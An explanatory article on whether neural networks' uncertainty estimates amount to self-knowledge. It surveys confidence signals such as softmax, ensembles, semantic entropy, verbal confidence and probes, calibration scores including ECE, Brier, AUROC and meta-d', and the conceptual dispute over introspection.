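# Do neural networks' uncertainty estimates show self-awareness? The signals, the tests and the dispute

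## What the claim means: from tracking errors to self-awareness

Many neural networks produce, along with an answer, a measure of how likely that answer is to be wrong, called an uncertainty estimate. The corresponding measure of how likely the answer is to be right is called confidence. Engineers want these numbers because a doctor or a driver ought to know when to stop trusting a machine. Some researchers and journalists have described a network whose confidence drops when it makes a mistake as knowing something about itself, or even as self-aware.

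A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can state how confident it is in an answer. For example, it might answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra, with 95% confidence, and that the Treaty of Tordesillas dates from 1492, with 55% confidence. Canberra is right, but the treaty dates from 1494. The model was more confident in its right answer than in its wrong one, which might seem to show that it noticed the second answer was weak.

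Two answers are too few to show much. A model that assigned 95% and 55% at random would get the order right half the time, and an answer given with 55% confidence should be wrong nearly as often as it is right. If the pattern held over ten thousand questions, that would rule out luck but leave several explanations. The model might have learned from its training text that people often get the dates of old treaties wrong and seldom miss a well-known capital, in which case anyone reading the questions could make the same guess about the model. Or the computation that produced the answer might have scored 1492 and 1494 almost equally, and the 55% might reflect that near-tie. Or a further process inside the network might have examined the answer after it was produced. All three would yield the same two numbers, but they imply very different things about the model's relation to itself.

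### What a network puts out

A neural network does arithmetic in a series of steps called layers. An image classifier takes in a photograph as a list of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using stored values called weights, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The list at a given layer for a given input is called a hidden state. The last layer produces a score for each category the network has learned, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, such as 0.7 for spoonbill, 0.2 for flamingo and 0.1 spread over the other categories. The classifier's answer is the category with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the right category usually gets the highest probability.

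A language model works in much the same way, except that its categories are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. So a language model offers two kinds of confidence. One is the set of probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer. The other is verbal confidence, a statement such as "95%", which the model produces token by token like any other text. The design does not force the two to agree, and van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) warn in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that they do not measure the same thing.

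Uncertainty has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input or the task. For example, a traffic sign smeared by motion blur stays unreadable no matter how many signs the network was trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the network has not learned, and more training data would reduce it. A classifier trained only on stop signs and no-lorries signs has this kind of uncertainty when it is shown a roadworks sign. Only epistemic uncertainty is about the network itself, so confidence that falls on blurred photographs may just be a good measure of blur.

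### Five claims

Someone who calls a network self-aware because of its confidence estimates may mean any of five things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

1. The signal tracks errors. Confidence runs higher on right answers than on wrong ones.
2. The model uses the signal to guide its behaviour, for instance by declining to answer when confidence is low.
3. The signal carries information that an outside observer lacks, so that somebody who saw only the model's inputs and behaviour could not predict its errors as well.
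4. The signal is a representation of the model's own state. It is about the model, and does not merely rise and fall with something in it.
5. The model is conscious of itself.

The list isn't quite a ladder. A network might hold private information about its errors and never act on it.

A smoke alarm shows why tracking does not amount to self-representation. Its signal tracks fires fairly well, and it responds by sounding a siren, but nobody supposes that it has any conception of the kitchen, let alone of itself. Smoke is outside the alarm, whereas a model's errors are its own, but a system can also track its own state without representing itself. Suppose a thermometer is attached to a computer's processor, and a metal strip in it bends with heat and closes a circuit that turns on the fan. The thermometer tracks the computer's own temperature and the computer responds, yet the computer need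 not contain any description of itself.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make the same point about language models. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of a hidden state passes a threshold. The rule could detect tampering reliably, and its output would read like a report on the model's inner life, but it would not monitor the state as such. They argue that one state is not about another merely because the two vary together. Similarly, a sentiment analysis network uses its hidden states to label a review as hostile, and no one takes that for introspection.

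Singh and colleagues use an analogy from programming to explain what more is needed. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a program with reflection can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. In their view, self-representation needs something like those descriptions, and accurate reports alone cannot show that a network has them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) similarly calls for evidence about the mechanism as well as the behaviour.

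Experiments on confidence compare a system's confidence estimates with its record of right and wrong answers, so they don't directly test whether it is conscious. Being conscious means that there is "something it is like" to be the system, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, and van Duijn and colleagues note that metacognition could in principle exist without any experience. Higher-order theories of consciousness, which are disputed, hold that a state becomes conscious when a further mechanism monitors it. For someone who accepts such a theory, good evidence that a system represents its own states would also be some evidence that it is conscious.

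### The vocabulary of self-knowledge

Metacognition means monitoring one's own cognitive performance and using the result to guide behaviour. A student who notices that they don't understand a proof, and rereads it, does both.

Introspection, in the strong sense, means forming representations of one's own internal states by accessing them. In one of the weaker senses, people learn about themselves through the same inferences they apply to everyone else, and Singh and colleagues grant that this sense is easier to satisfy.

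A system has privileged access when it has information about its own states that an outside observer of its inputs and behaviour lacks. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, give hunger as an example. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your face, your words or some physiological measurement. Their strict test for language models requires a quantity that nobody can reliably recover from the model's input and output texts, but that the model can recover because its internal states encode it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that, on the evidence so far, such access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

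On a first-order account, confidence comes from the same signal that produced the answer. In the treaty example, the signal favored 1492 only slightly over 1494, and the 55% confidence reflects that small margin.

On a second-order account, confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation of the answer. A further process compares the answer "1492" with what else the network has stored about the 1490s and returns a confidence of 55%.

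The contrast comes from research on human confidence, where psychologists look for cases in which the two accounts predict different behaviour, though their predictions are often the same. Even a second-order account does not show that the system represents itself, since a process that checks the answer "1492" might treat it exactly as it would treat a stranger's answer.

### How "introspective" and "self-aware" entered machine learning

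The term "introspection" came into this field through robotics. Aaron Morris's doctoral thesis on robots for mines and tunnels, *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments* (2007), used "robotic introspection" for software that models and monitors the robot's own computational state, so that the robot can cope with failing hardware or a bad assumption in its code. This use of the word was fairly literal, because the software monitored something inside the robot.

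The meaning shifted in 2013, when Grimmett, Paul and colleagues applied the word to classifiers in *Knowing When We Don't Know*. They wanted a classifier that is uncertain when it makes mistakes and certain when it is right. They trained five, none of them a neural network, to tell stop signs from signs that prohibit lorries, and all five did so almost perfectly. They then tested them on kinds of sign absent from the training data, where either answer was bound to be wrong and the sensible response was to split the probability evenly. On a scale from 0 (all the probability on one class) to 1 (an even split), a nonlinear Gaussian process classifier averaged between 0.26 and 0.80 across five new kinds of sign, while LogitBoost, a common alternative, never averaged above 0.03. They explain that a Gaussian process averages over all the models that could fit the training data, and that these models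 disagree more the further an input lies from that data. This is a good result about tracking errors, but it doesn't involve one part of the classifier inspecting another.

Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues (2013), in *Driven Learning for Driving*, used this kind of uncertainty to choose which data a human should label. In a longer treatment, *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues defined an introspective classifier as one that gives appropriate probabilities, and added a decision. A car must stop or go when there may be something in the road, and it takes whichever action has the lower expected loss. Suppose a collision is ten times as bad as a needless stop. Then the car should go only if the probability of an obstacle is below 1 in 11, so a classifier that is mistaken but unsure, with a probability near 50%, will make it stop. Confidence does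 guide behaviour here, but through a rule that an engineer wrote and that sits outside the classifier.

*Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) has the widest gap between what a system is called and what it does. A footnote defines introspection as the "act or process of self-awareness". The system was a small drone that flew through a forest by camera, with a separate learned model that predicted from the video alone whether the drone's vision software was about to fail. When the failure score passed 0.5, the drone broke off and flew a set of emergency manoeuvres until its view improved. The predictor used neither the vision software's internal workings nor its output on the current image. Daftry and colleagues count that as an advantage, because the same method then suits any vision system. But it also puts the predictor in the position of an outside observer who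 sees the input and has learned from a record of past failures. The failure score tracked errors and changed the drone's flight without any privileged access to the vision software.

By 2021 the usage of "introspective" had settled. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) attributes to earlier work the definition that a perception algorithm is introspective if it can predict errors in its own output. In *Introspective Robot Perception using Smoothed Predictions from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Feng, Durner and colleagues extended the term to uncertainty estimates from neural networks.

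The popular version is about as old. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) presented a way for a network to estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty without repeated sampling. In 2020 the news site ScienceAlert compared the work to Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and called the result a "self-awareness of trustworthiness". The phrase referred to a more modest experiment, in which a network estimated depth in images and was least certain where its estimates were wrong.

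Prabhushankar and AlRegib meant something different again in *Introspective Learning*, a 2022 paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They start from John Locke's division of experience into sensation and reflection. Sensation is a trained classifier labelling a photograph "spoonbill". Reflection is asking "why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", and repeating the question for every other category the network has learned. To express this mathematically, they supply the label "flamingo" and compute the change it would induce in the network's weights (the gradient of the loss). A small second network takes the results for all the categories and makes the final decision. On noisy images the method was 4% more robust and 42% less prone to calibration errors, which are mismatches between confidence and accuracy. They expected no gain on clean images like those in the training set, because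 there the gradients add nothing to the first network's output. The method draws on the network's own weights, but it uses them to answer a question about which bird is in the picture.

With language models, researchers began to write about self-knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured it by testing whether models could spot unanswerable questions. Their test set, SelfAware, contains 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones. They counted a reply as uncertain if it closely resembled any sentence in a list of sentences expressing uncertainty. GPT-4, the best model they tried, scored 75.5 out of 100, against 84.9 for two human volunteers. However, a model can recognize an unanswerable question without knowing anything about itself. For example, one of the questions is whether we are alone in the universe, and a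 model can do well on it by knowing that nobody has the answer.

The term "metacognition" has a similar history. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) date the term's rise in language model research to 2023. They find that it has no agreed definition and that many papers use it when a model simply reviews and revises its output.

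## How a network produces an uncertainty estimate

Researchers can get an uncertainty estimate from a neural network in several ways. Sometimes the network produces the estimate itself, as when a chatbot states that it is "95%" confident. More often, an experimenter computes the estimate from the network's outputs or hidden states, and the network never receives the result. This difference matters a lot for whether the estimate could count as self-knowledge.

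### The output probabilities

The cheapest estimate uses the probabilities that a classifier puts out anyway. With K categories, the formula that turns the last layer's scores z into these probabilities is called softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Scores of 4, 2 and 1 for spoonbill, flamingo and heron become probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The largest, 84.4%, is the network's confidence.

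Entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest:

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

The result, measured in bits, is 0 when one category has all the probability. It is highest when every category has an equal share, which gives 1 bit for two categories and 2 bits for four. The bird example has an entropy of 0.76 bits. Two predictions can have the same largest probability and different entropies. For example, a 60/40/0 split has 0.97 bits and a 60/20/20 split has 1.37.

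Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made the largest softmax probability the standard baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They also tried a measure closely related to entropy, which gave highly correlated results. Taken at face value, the probabilities were misleading. A classifier for small photographs in ten categories had an average confidence of 80% in its wrong answers, and a classifier for handwritten digits averaged 91% on random noise. But the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones well. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the photograph classifier, the right one had the higher confidence 93% of the time.

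Part of the trouble is the exponential function in the formula, which magnifies small differences between scores. Raising the spoonbill score from 4 to 5 lifts its probability from 84.4% to 93.6%. Another problem is that the probabilities must add up to 1 over the categories the network has learned. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, imagine a postcode reader that scans a squashed bug on the page. It has no "none of the above" option, so it has to spread its probability over the ten digits.

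Rudner and Toner also argue that training aims at accurate answers rather than calibrated probabilities, so there is no particular reason to trust a score of 99.9% more than one of 95%. This seems too strong. The usual training procedure penalizes a classifier according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right category. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) explains that a classifier gets the best expected score under this rule only by giving the true probabilities. Rudner and Toner grant in an endnote that the rule somewhat discourages confident errors. However, the rule applies only to the training examples and does little to constrain the network's confidence on other inputs.

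The softmax probabilities a network produces are about the picture. If the output is "spoonbill, 84.4%", an experimenter has to reinterpret it as "this classifier has an 84.4% chance of being right".

### Disagreement among networks

Training produces one setting of a network's weights, but many others would have fitted the training data about as well. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) argue in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that this is why softmax output is a poor measure of a model's confidence. On inputs far from the training data, these settings give different predictions. A single network gives only one of them, and softmax can assign it a probability close to 1. Comparing predictions from several settings shows how much the answer depends on which one training happened to produce.

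Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles, which estimate uncertainty by averaging the probabilities that several networks give for the same input. The networks, five by default, have the same design and training data, but each starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different random order. The researchers also tried training each network on a different random sample of the data, which is common with other kinds of model, but this made the results worse.

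Deep ensembles work because networks with different starting points tend to learn quite different solutions, whose predictions diverge most on unfamiliar inputs. However, an ensemble of five networks takes five times the computing to train and run, and five times the storage. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still treat deep ensembles as the gold standard for classifiers, though they note that the advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

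Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that takes less computation. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on and ran the same input through the network many times, with different units zeroed each time. They used the average of the outputs as the prediction and their spread as the uncertainty. They proved that this approximates a Gaussian process, the kind of model that did best in the road-sign experiments of Grimmett and colleagues.

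One of their tests used about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air above Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They trained networks on the earlier part of the record and had them predict values far beyond it. An ordinary network confidently gave a senseless value. With dropout left on, the prediction was also senseless, but the results varied so widely between passes that it was clearly unreliable.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run, and it works on any network that was trained with dropout. Each estimate takes as many passes as the experimenter chooses, although the passes can run at the same time. But the networks produced by dropout share most of their weights, so they tend to make similar predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the method therefore underestimates epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data, and generally does worse than a deep ensemble.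 Monte Carlo dropout is still a common baseline.

In both methods the experimenter computes the estimate. The members of an ensemble have no access to one another's answers, so their disagreement isn't a form of self-knowledge. Dropout involves only one network, but a program outside it switches units off, records the output of each pass and calculates the spread. The network doesn't compare the passes itself.

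### Splitting the total

Disagreement matters because it offers a way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged probabilities measures its total uncertainty. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) divided this total into two parts for Bayesian networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights in place of fixed values. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) give the version for an ordinary ensemble in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*:

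total uncertainty = average entropy of the members + their disagreement

For M members with predictions p₁ to p_M, whose average is p̄, this becomes:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ D(pₘ ‖ p̄)

Here D(pₘ ‖ p̄) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a member's probabilities are from the average and is 0 when they are the same. The disagreement term is also the mutual information between the right answer and the choice of member. This is how much your uncertainty about the answer would fall, on average, if you learned which member to believe. Researchers usually interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

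Suppose two networks must decide whether a photograph shows a stop sign or a no-lorries sign. The table gives three possible outcomes, listing each network's probability for stop first and for no-lorries second.

| Network A | Network B | Total (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 95/5 | 5/95 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 95/5, wrong | 95/5, wrong | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

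When both networks give 50/50, perhaps because the photograph is badly blurred, the total entropy is 1 bit and none of it comes from disagreement. When one gives 95/5 and the other 5/95, their average is again 50/50, so the total is still 1 bit. But each network's own prediction is fairly confident, with an entropy of only 0.29 bits, and the other 0.71 bits come from disagreement between them. Splitting the total this way can distinguish a blurred sign from an unfamiliar one, which total entropy alone can't do.

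If the photograph shows a no-lorries sign but both networks give 95% to stop, the total uncertainty is just 0.29 bits and the disagreement is 0. The ensemble would have produced the same numbers if both networks had been right, because the formula doesn't include the correct answer. Rudner and Toner warn about this case, in which an ensemble gives a false impression of confidence. It is plausible because the members learn from the same data and can pick up the same mistake. Adding more members won't help if they all share the error.

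Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics of the split but dispute its usual interpretation. If a very large ensemble has no information about the sign, and its members' probabilities for stop are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, one would expect its epistemic uncertainty to be as high as possible. However, its members' disagreement is only about 0.28 bits. Disagreement reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the members are certain of stop and the other half are certain of no-lorries. Wimmer and colleagues think this is backwards, because the second ensemble's predictions at least rule out the probabilities in between.

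They also argue that the average entropy is only the ensemble's current estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty. Two poorly trained networks might both give 50/50 probabilities for a sharp photograph, and the formula would still attribute the whole bit of entropy to the input. Disagreement is therefore good evidence that the networks have something left to learn, but agreement is only weak evidence that they don't.

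### Token probabilities and sampled answers

Language models need different methods because training five of them is extremely expensive and an answer is a string of tokens rather than a single category. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts the methods into four groups, which use token probabilities, agreement among several answers, the model's internal states, or the model's own check of its answer. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) add hybrids of the first two and describe all the groups except the internal-state methods as the most widely adopted in practice.

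Token probabilities are the signal most similar to softmax confidence. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers get lower values because they have more factors, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) writes it as the exponential of the average token log-probability (the logarithm of the probability a token received). If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71. The calculation takes almost no extra computation, but it requires access to the token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. As with a classifier, the experimenter computes the confidence from the network's probabilities.

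These probabilities depend on wording as well as facts. A model might divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so each wording has a low probability even though all three name the same city.

Sampling avoids this problem. An experimenter asks the same question several times, with the random choice of tokens switched on, and counts how often each answer appears. Suppose a model dates the Treaty of Tordesillas to 1492 six times out of ten, to 1494 three times and to 1493 once. The output consistency is 60%, even though 1492 is wrong.

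Counting is easy with dates, but free text requires some way to decide which answers agree. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy for this purpose. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers go together if each entails the other, and a separate language model trained to recognize entailment makes that judgment.
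3. Add up the probabilities of the answers within each group, and compute the entropy over the groups.

Suppose ten samples contain "Paris" four times and each of the two longer wordings three times. The entropy is 1.57 bits over the wordings and 0 over the meanings, because all ten samples fall into one group. If the ten answers had named five different cities twice each, the semantic entropy would have been 2.32 bits. Some versions only count the samples in each group, so they also work when token probabilities are unavailable.

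Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) brought the method to a wide audience with *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They aimed it at confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. The restriction to arbitrary answers matters because a model that has learned a false date and repeats it in every sample has a semantic entropy of 0, just as two networks that make the same error show no disagreement.

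Related methods skip the grouping and score how similar each pair of answers is. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, and two of this kind did best overall. One adds up how similar each answer is to the rest, and the other estimates how many distinct meanings the answers contain. Ou and colleagues put most such methods in their middle tier for computation, since they need several calls to the model and often a second model to compare the answers.

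Output consistency is measured by comparing several of a model's answers to the same question. The model produces the answers, but the comparison happens outside it. It generates each answer without access to the others, unless someone pastes them into the conversation. Someone who can only type questions into a chatbot can measure its output consistency, so the measure can't by itself be an example of privileged access.

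### Verbal confidence

Experimenters can also ask the model how confident it is. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) traces this approach to several papers from 2022. In one common form, the experimenter shows the model a question and its answer and asks for the probability that the answer is correct. In another, the model gives the answer and the probability in the same reply, sometimes after reasoning step by step. Both forms need at most one extra call to the model and no access to its internals.

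*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes some refinements. The experimenter can ask for several candidate answers with a confidence for each, which helps reduce overconfidence because the model has to consider alternatives. A stricter version adds "none of the above" and requires the confidences to sum to 1, so the reply resembles a classifier's output. Other methods use phrases such as "I am not very sure" instead of numbers, and people or another model then translate each phrase into a score, perhaps 0.3.

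P(True) combines features of verbal confidence and token probabilities. The experimenter asks the model whether its proposed answer is true, and uses the probability the model gives to the token "True" instead of the word it prints. This can give a fine-grained score, whereas the printed reply would be only "True" or "False". Ou and colleagues object that such methods add a second uncertain judgment to the first, because the model can be wrong about the answer and also wrong about whether that answer is right. The same objection applies to verbal confidence and to people who check their own work.

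Verbal confidence is more plausibly the model's own estimate than any of the signals above, because the model generates a statement about its answer. But training shapes that statement, like all the model's text. Wang and Zhang say the main weakness of these methods is that the stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication rather than the model's knowledge. A model trained on cautious writing may print "70%" where one trained on bolder writing prints "95%", even if both are right equally often.

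Verbal confidence and sampling also work well together, so hybrids are now common. For instance, an experimenter can sample ten answers, collect a stated confidence with each, and give more weight to the answers with higher confidence. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a different hybrid, CoCoA, which combines the model's internal confidence with the consistency of its outputs. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need no access to a model's internals. No method was best under all conditions, but hybrids performed well under most.

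### Probes on hidden states

The remaining family looks inside the network. An experimenter puts, say, 5,000 trivia questions to a language model, saves the hidden state at one layer as the model finishes each answer, and marks every answer right or wrong. A small classifier called a probe then learns to predict the marks from the hidden states. In its simplest form it has one weight for each number in the hidden state h, plus a constant b:

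probability of being right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)))

Once trained, the probe needs a single pass through the model and very little arithmetic. Collecting the marked answers and training the probe take more work, and Ou and colleagues put methods that need such training in their most resource-intensive tier. The experimenter also needs access to the hidden states, which rules out most commercial models.

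A probe can also learn to predict things other than whether an answer is right. Semantic entropy probes estimate semantic entropy from the hidden state, without sampling ten answers each time. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a similar method for classifiers, deep deterministic uncertainty, which doesn't need any marked errors. It records where the hidden states of the training images lie and treats a new image as unfamiliar if its hidden state falls in a sparsely populated region. It detects unfamiliar images about as well as a deep ensemble does, with roughly as much computation as a single network.

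The experimenter also produces the estimates that come from probes. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information that can predict errors, but the model may not use it. The information might also concern only how hard the question is, which anyone reading the question could judge.

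## How confidence is scored against accuracy

To check whether a network's confidence tracks its errors, researchers need its confidence in each answer and a judgment of whether that answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the standard scores use only these two inputs. The judgment is easy to get when a test has an answer key. When nobody has marked the answers, some researchers use output consistency as a stand-in for accuracy.

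The scores measure two properties, calibration and discrimination, and a model can have either without the other. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a well-calibrated model gives 70% confidence to a thousand answers, about 700 should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Four scores

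Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, for instance 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. In each bin it takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and it then averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here N is the total number of answers and nₘ the number in bin m. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. The result depends on how the experimenter draws the bins. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) reports that on a test of general knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers. The answers and confidences were identical in both cases, so small differences in ECE don't mean much.

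The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared gap between the confidence p in an answer and the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and you get the best expected score by reporting your actual probability of being right. If you have a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% gives you an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 50% gives 0.25 and reporting 100% gives 0.30. However, accuracy, calibration and discrimination all affect the score, so you can't tell from a single Brier score which of them is responsible for a good or bad score.

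AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of someone who assigns 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. That person has an AUROC of 1 but terrible calibration.

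The last score measures what a user would gain if the model declined to answer when its confidence was low. If the model answers only the fraction k of questions on which it is most confident, then:

gain(k) = accuracy on that fraction − accuracy on all questions

Plotting accuracy against the share of questions declined gives an accuracy-rejection curve, which the prediction-rejection ratio condenses into one number.

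### Calibration without discrimination

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. Model A gives 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, and gives 95% confidence to its right answers and 60% to its wrong ones.

Model A's ECE is 0 because its confidence equals its accuracy in the only bin it uses. Model B uses two bins. Its 95% bin holds 80% of the answers, all of them right, so confidence and accuracy differ by 0.05. Its 60% bin holds the other 20%, all wrong, so they differ by 0.60. Model B's ECE is therefore 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16.

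| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.16 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.090 | 0.074 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy after declining the least confident 20% | 90% | 100% |

Model B has the worse ECE, but only its confidence helps a user decide which answers to trust. Anyone could produce Model A's confidence by looking up its accuracy on an earlier test and writing that number next to every answer. Even the weakest of the five claims about self-awareness, that the signal tracks errors, is false of Model A.

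Researchers disagree about which property to prioritize. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in practice, because users need the confidence scores themselves to be meaningful. Cacioli recommends choosing models by how informative their confidence is, even if their ECE is higher. For assessing self-knowledge, Cacioli's priority seems right, partly because engineers can often correct poor calibration from outside the model.

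### Temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper by Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger, found that the image classifiers of the time were often badly overconfident. Its correction, now the best known, has a single adjustable number and removed most of the problem. It is a simplified form of an older method called Platt scaling. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still lists both methods as ways to recalibrate a model after training.

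The correction, known as temperature scaling, divides all of the network's final scores by a number T before the softmax formula turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

When T is above 1, the probabilities move closer together. In the earlier bird example, T = 2 lowers the probability of spoonbill from 84.4% to 62.9%. After training, engineers choose the T that scores best on labelled examples the network hasn't seen, using the same logarithmic rule as in training.

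In a multiple-choice test, an experimenter can take a language model's scores for options A to D and treat them like a classifier's scores for its categories. Dividing the scores by T never changes which option is highest, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same while its confidence moves closer to its accuracy.

AUROC depends on how confidence ranks answers across questions. Temperature scaling preserves this ranking exactly when each question has two options, but with more options, two questions can swap places. Suppose one answer has 88.1% and a single serious rival, and another has 89.1% and three equally weak rivals. With T = 2, they get 72.8% and 62.3%, because the second answer loses probability to three rivals at once. So reports that temperature scaling leaves the ranking unchanged are only roughly true across questions, although it does exactly preserve the order of options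 within each question.

The temperature setting in chatbots uses the same formula for a different purpose. The program draws tokens at random from the adjusted probabilities, so changing the temperature can change the answer.

Temperature scaling can make a network well calibrated without making it any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. An engineer uses an answer key to measure how overconfident the network is, then corrects for it. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge unless we know how the model became calibrated. Such a correction would not help Model A, which would still give every answer the same confidence.

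### The psychologists' measures

AUROC tends to be higher on easier tasks, a weakness psychologists have known about for years. They therefore distinguish Type-1 performance, which is how well someone does a task such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, from Type-2 performance, which is how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. AUROC, as used here, is a Type-2 measure.

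Signal detection theory provides a way to compare them. It assumes that each sentence produces some amount of evidence, with random noise added, and that positive sentences produce more on average. The subject answers "positive" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Type-1 sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

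The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the subject labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that the subject labels positive. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A subject with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% therefore has a d′ of about 2, the difference between the two z values.

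In this picture, wrong answers mostly come from evidence that noise has pushed just over the cut-off. When d′ is high, the evidence for right answers usually lies far beyond the cut-off, so they are easy to tell from wrong ones. AUROC then rises even if the subject is no better at monitoring.

To correct for this, psychologists compute meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the subject's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. A subject with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.5 has an M-ratio of 0.75, which means that the confidence ratings reflected only part of the evidence available. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge recent findings that the M-ratio still depends somewhat on task performance and bias.

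In one study, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the". Each model did at least 10,000 trials per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC largely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9, and was misleading in one comparison, where DeepSeek on the sentiment task had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio than Mistral on the speech-or-writing task.

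An M-ratio below 1 is expected on a first-order account, where confidence is a somewhat degraded reading of the evidence behind the answer. It doesn't rule out a second-order account, since a separate evaluation could also be poor. A ratio reliably above 1 would be more informative, because the confidence would then contain information that the answer hadn't used. Servajean and Servajean note that this can happen when more evidence accumulates between the answer and the rating, but none of their models showed it. They take no position on whether the models monitor themselves.

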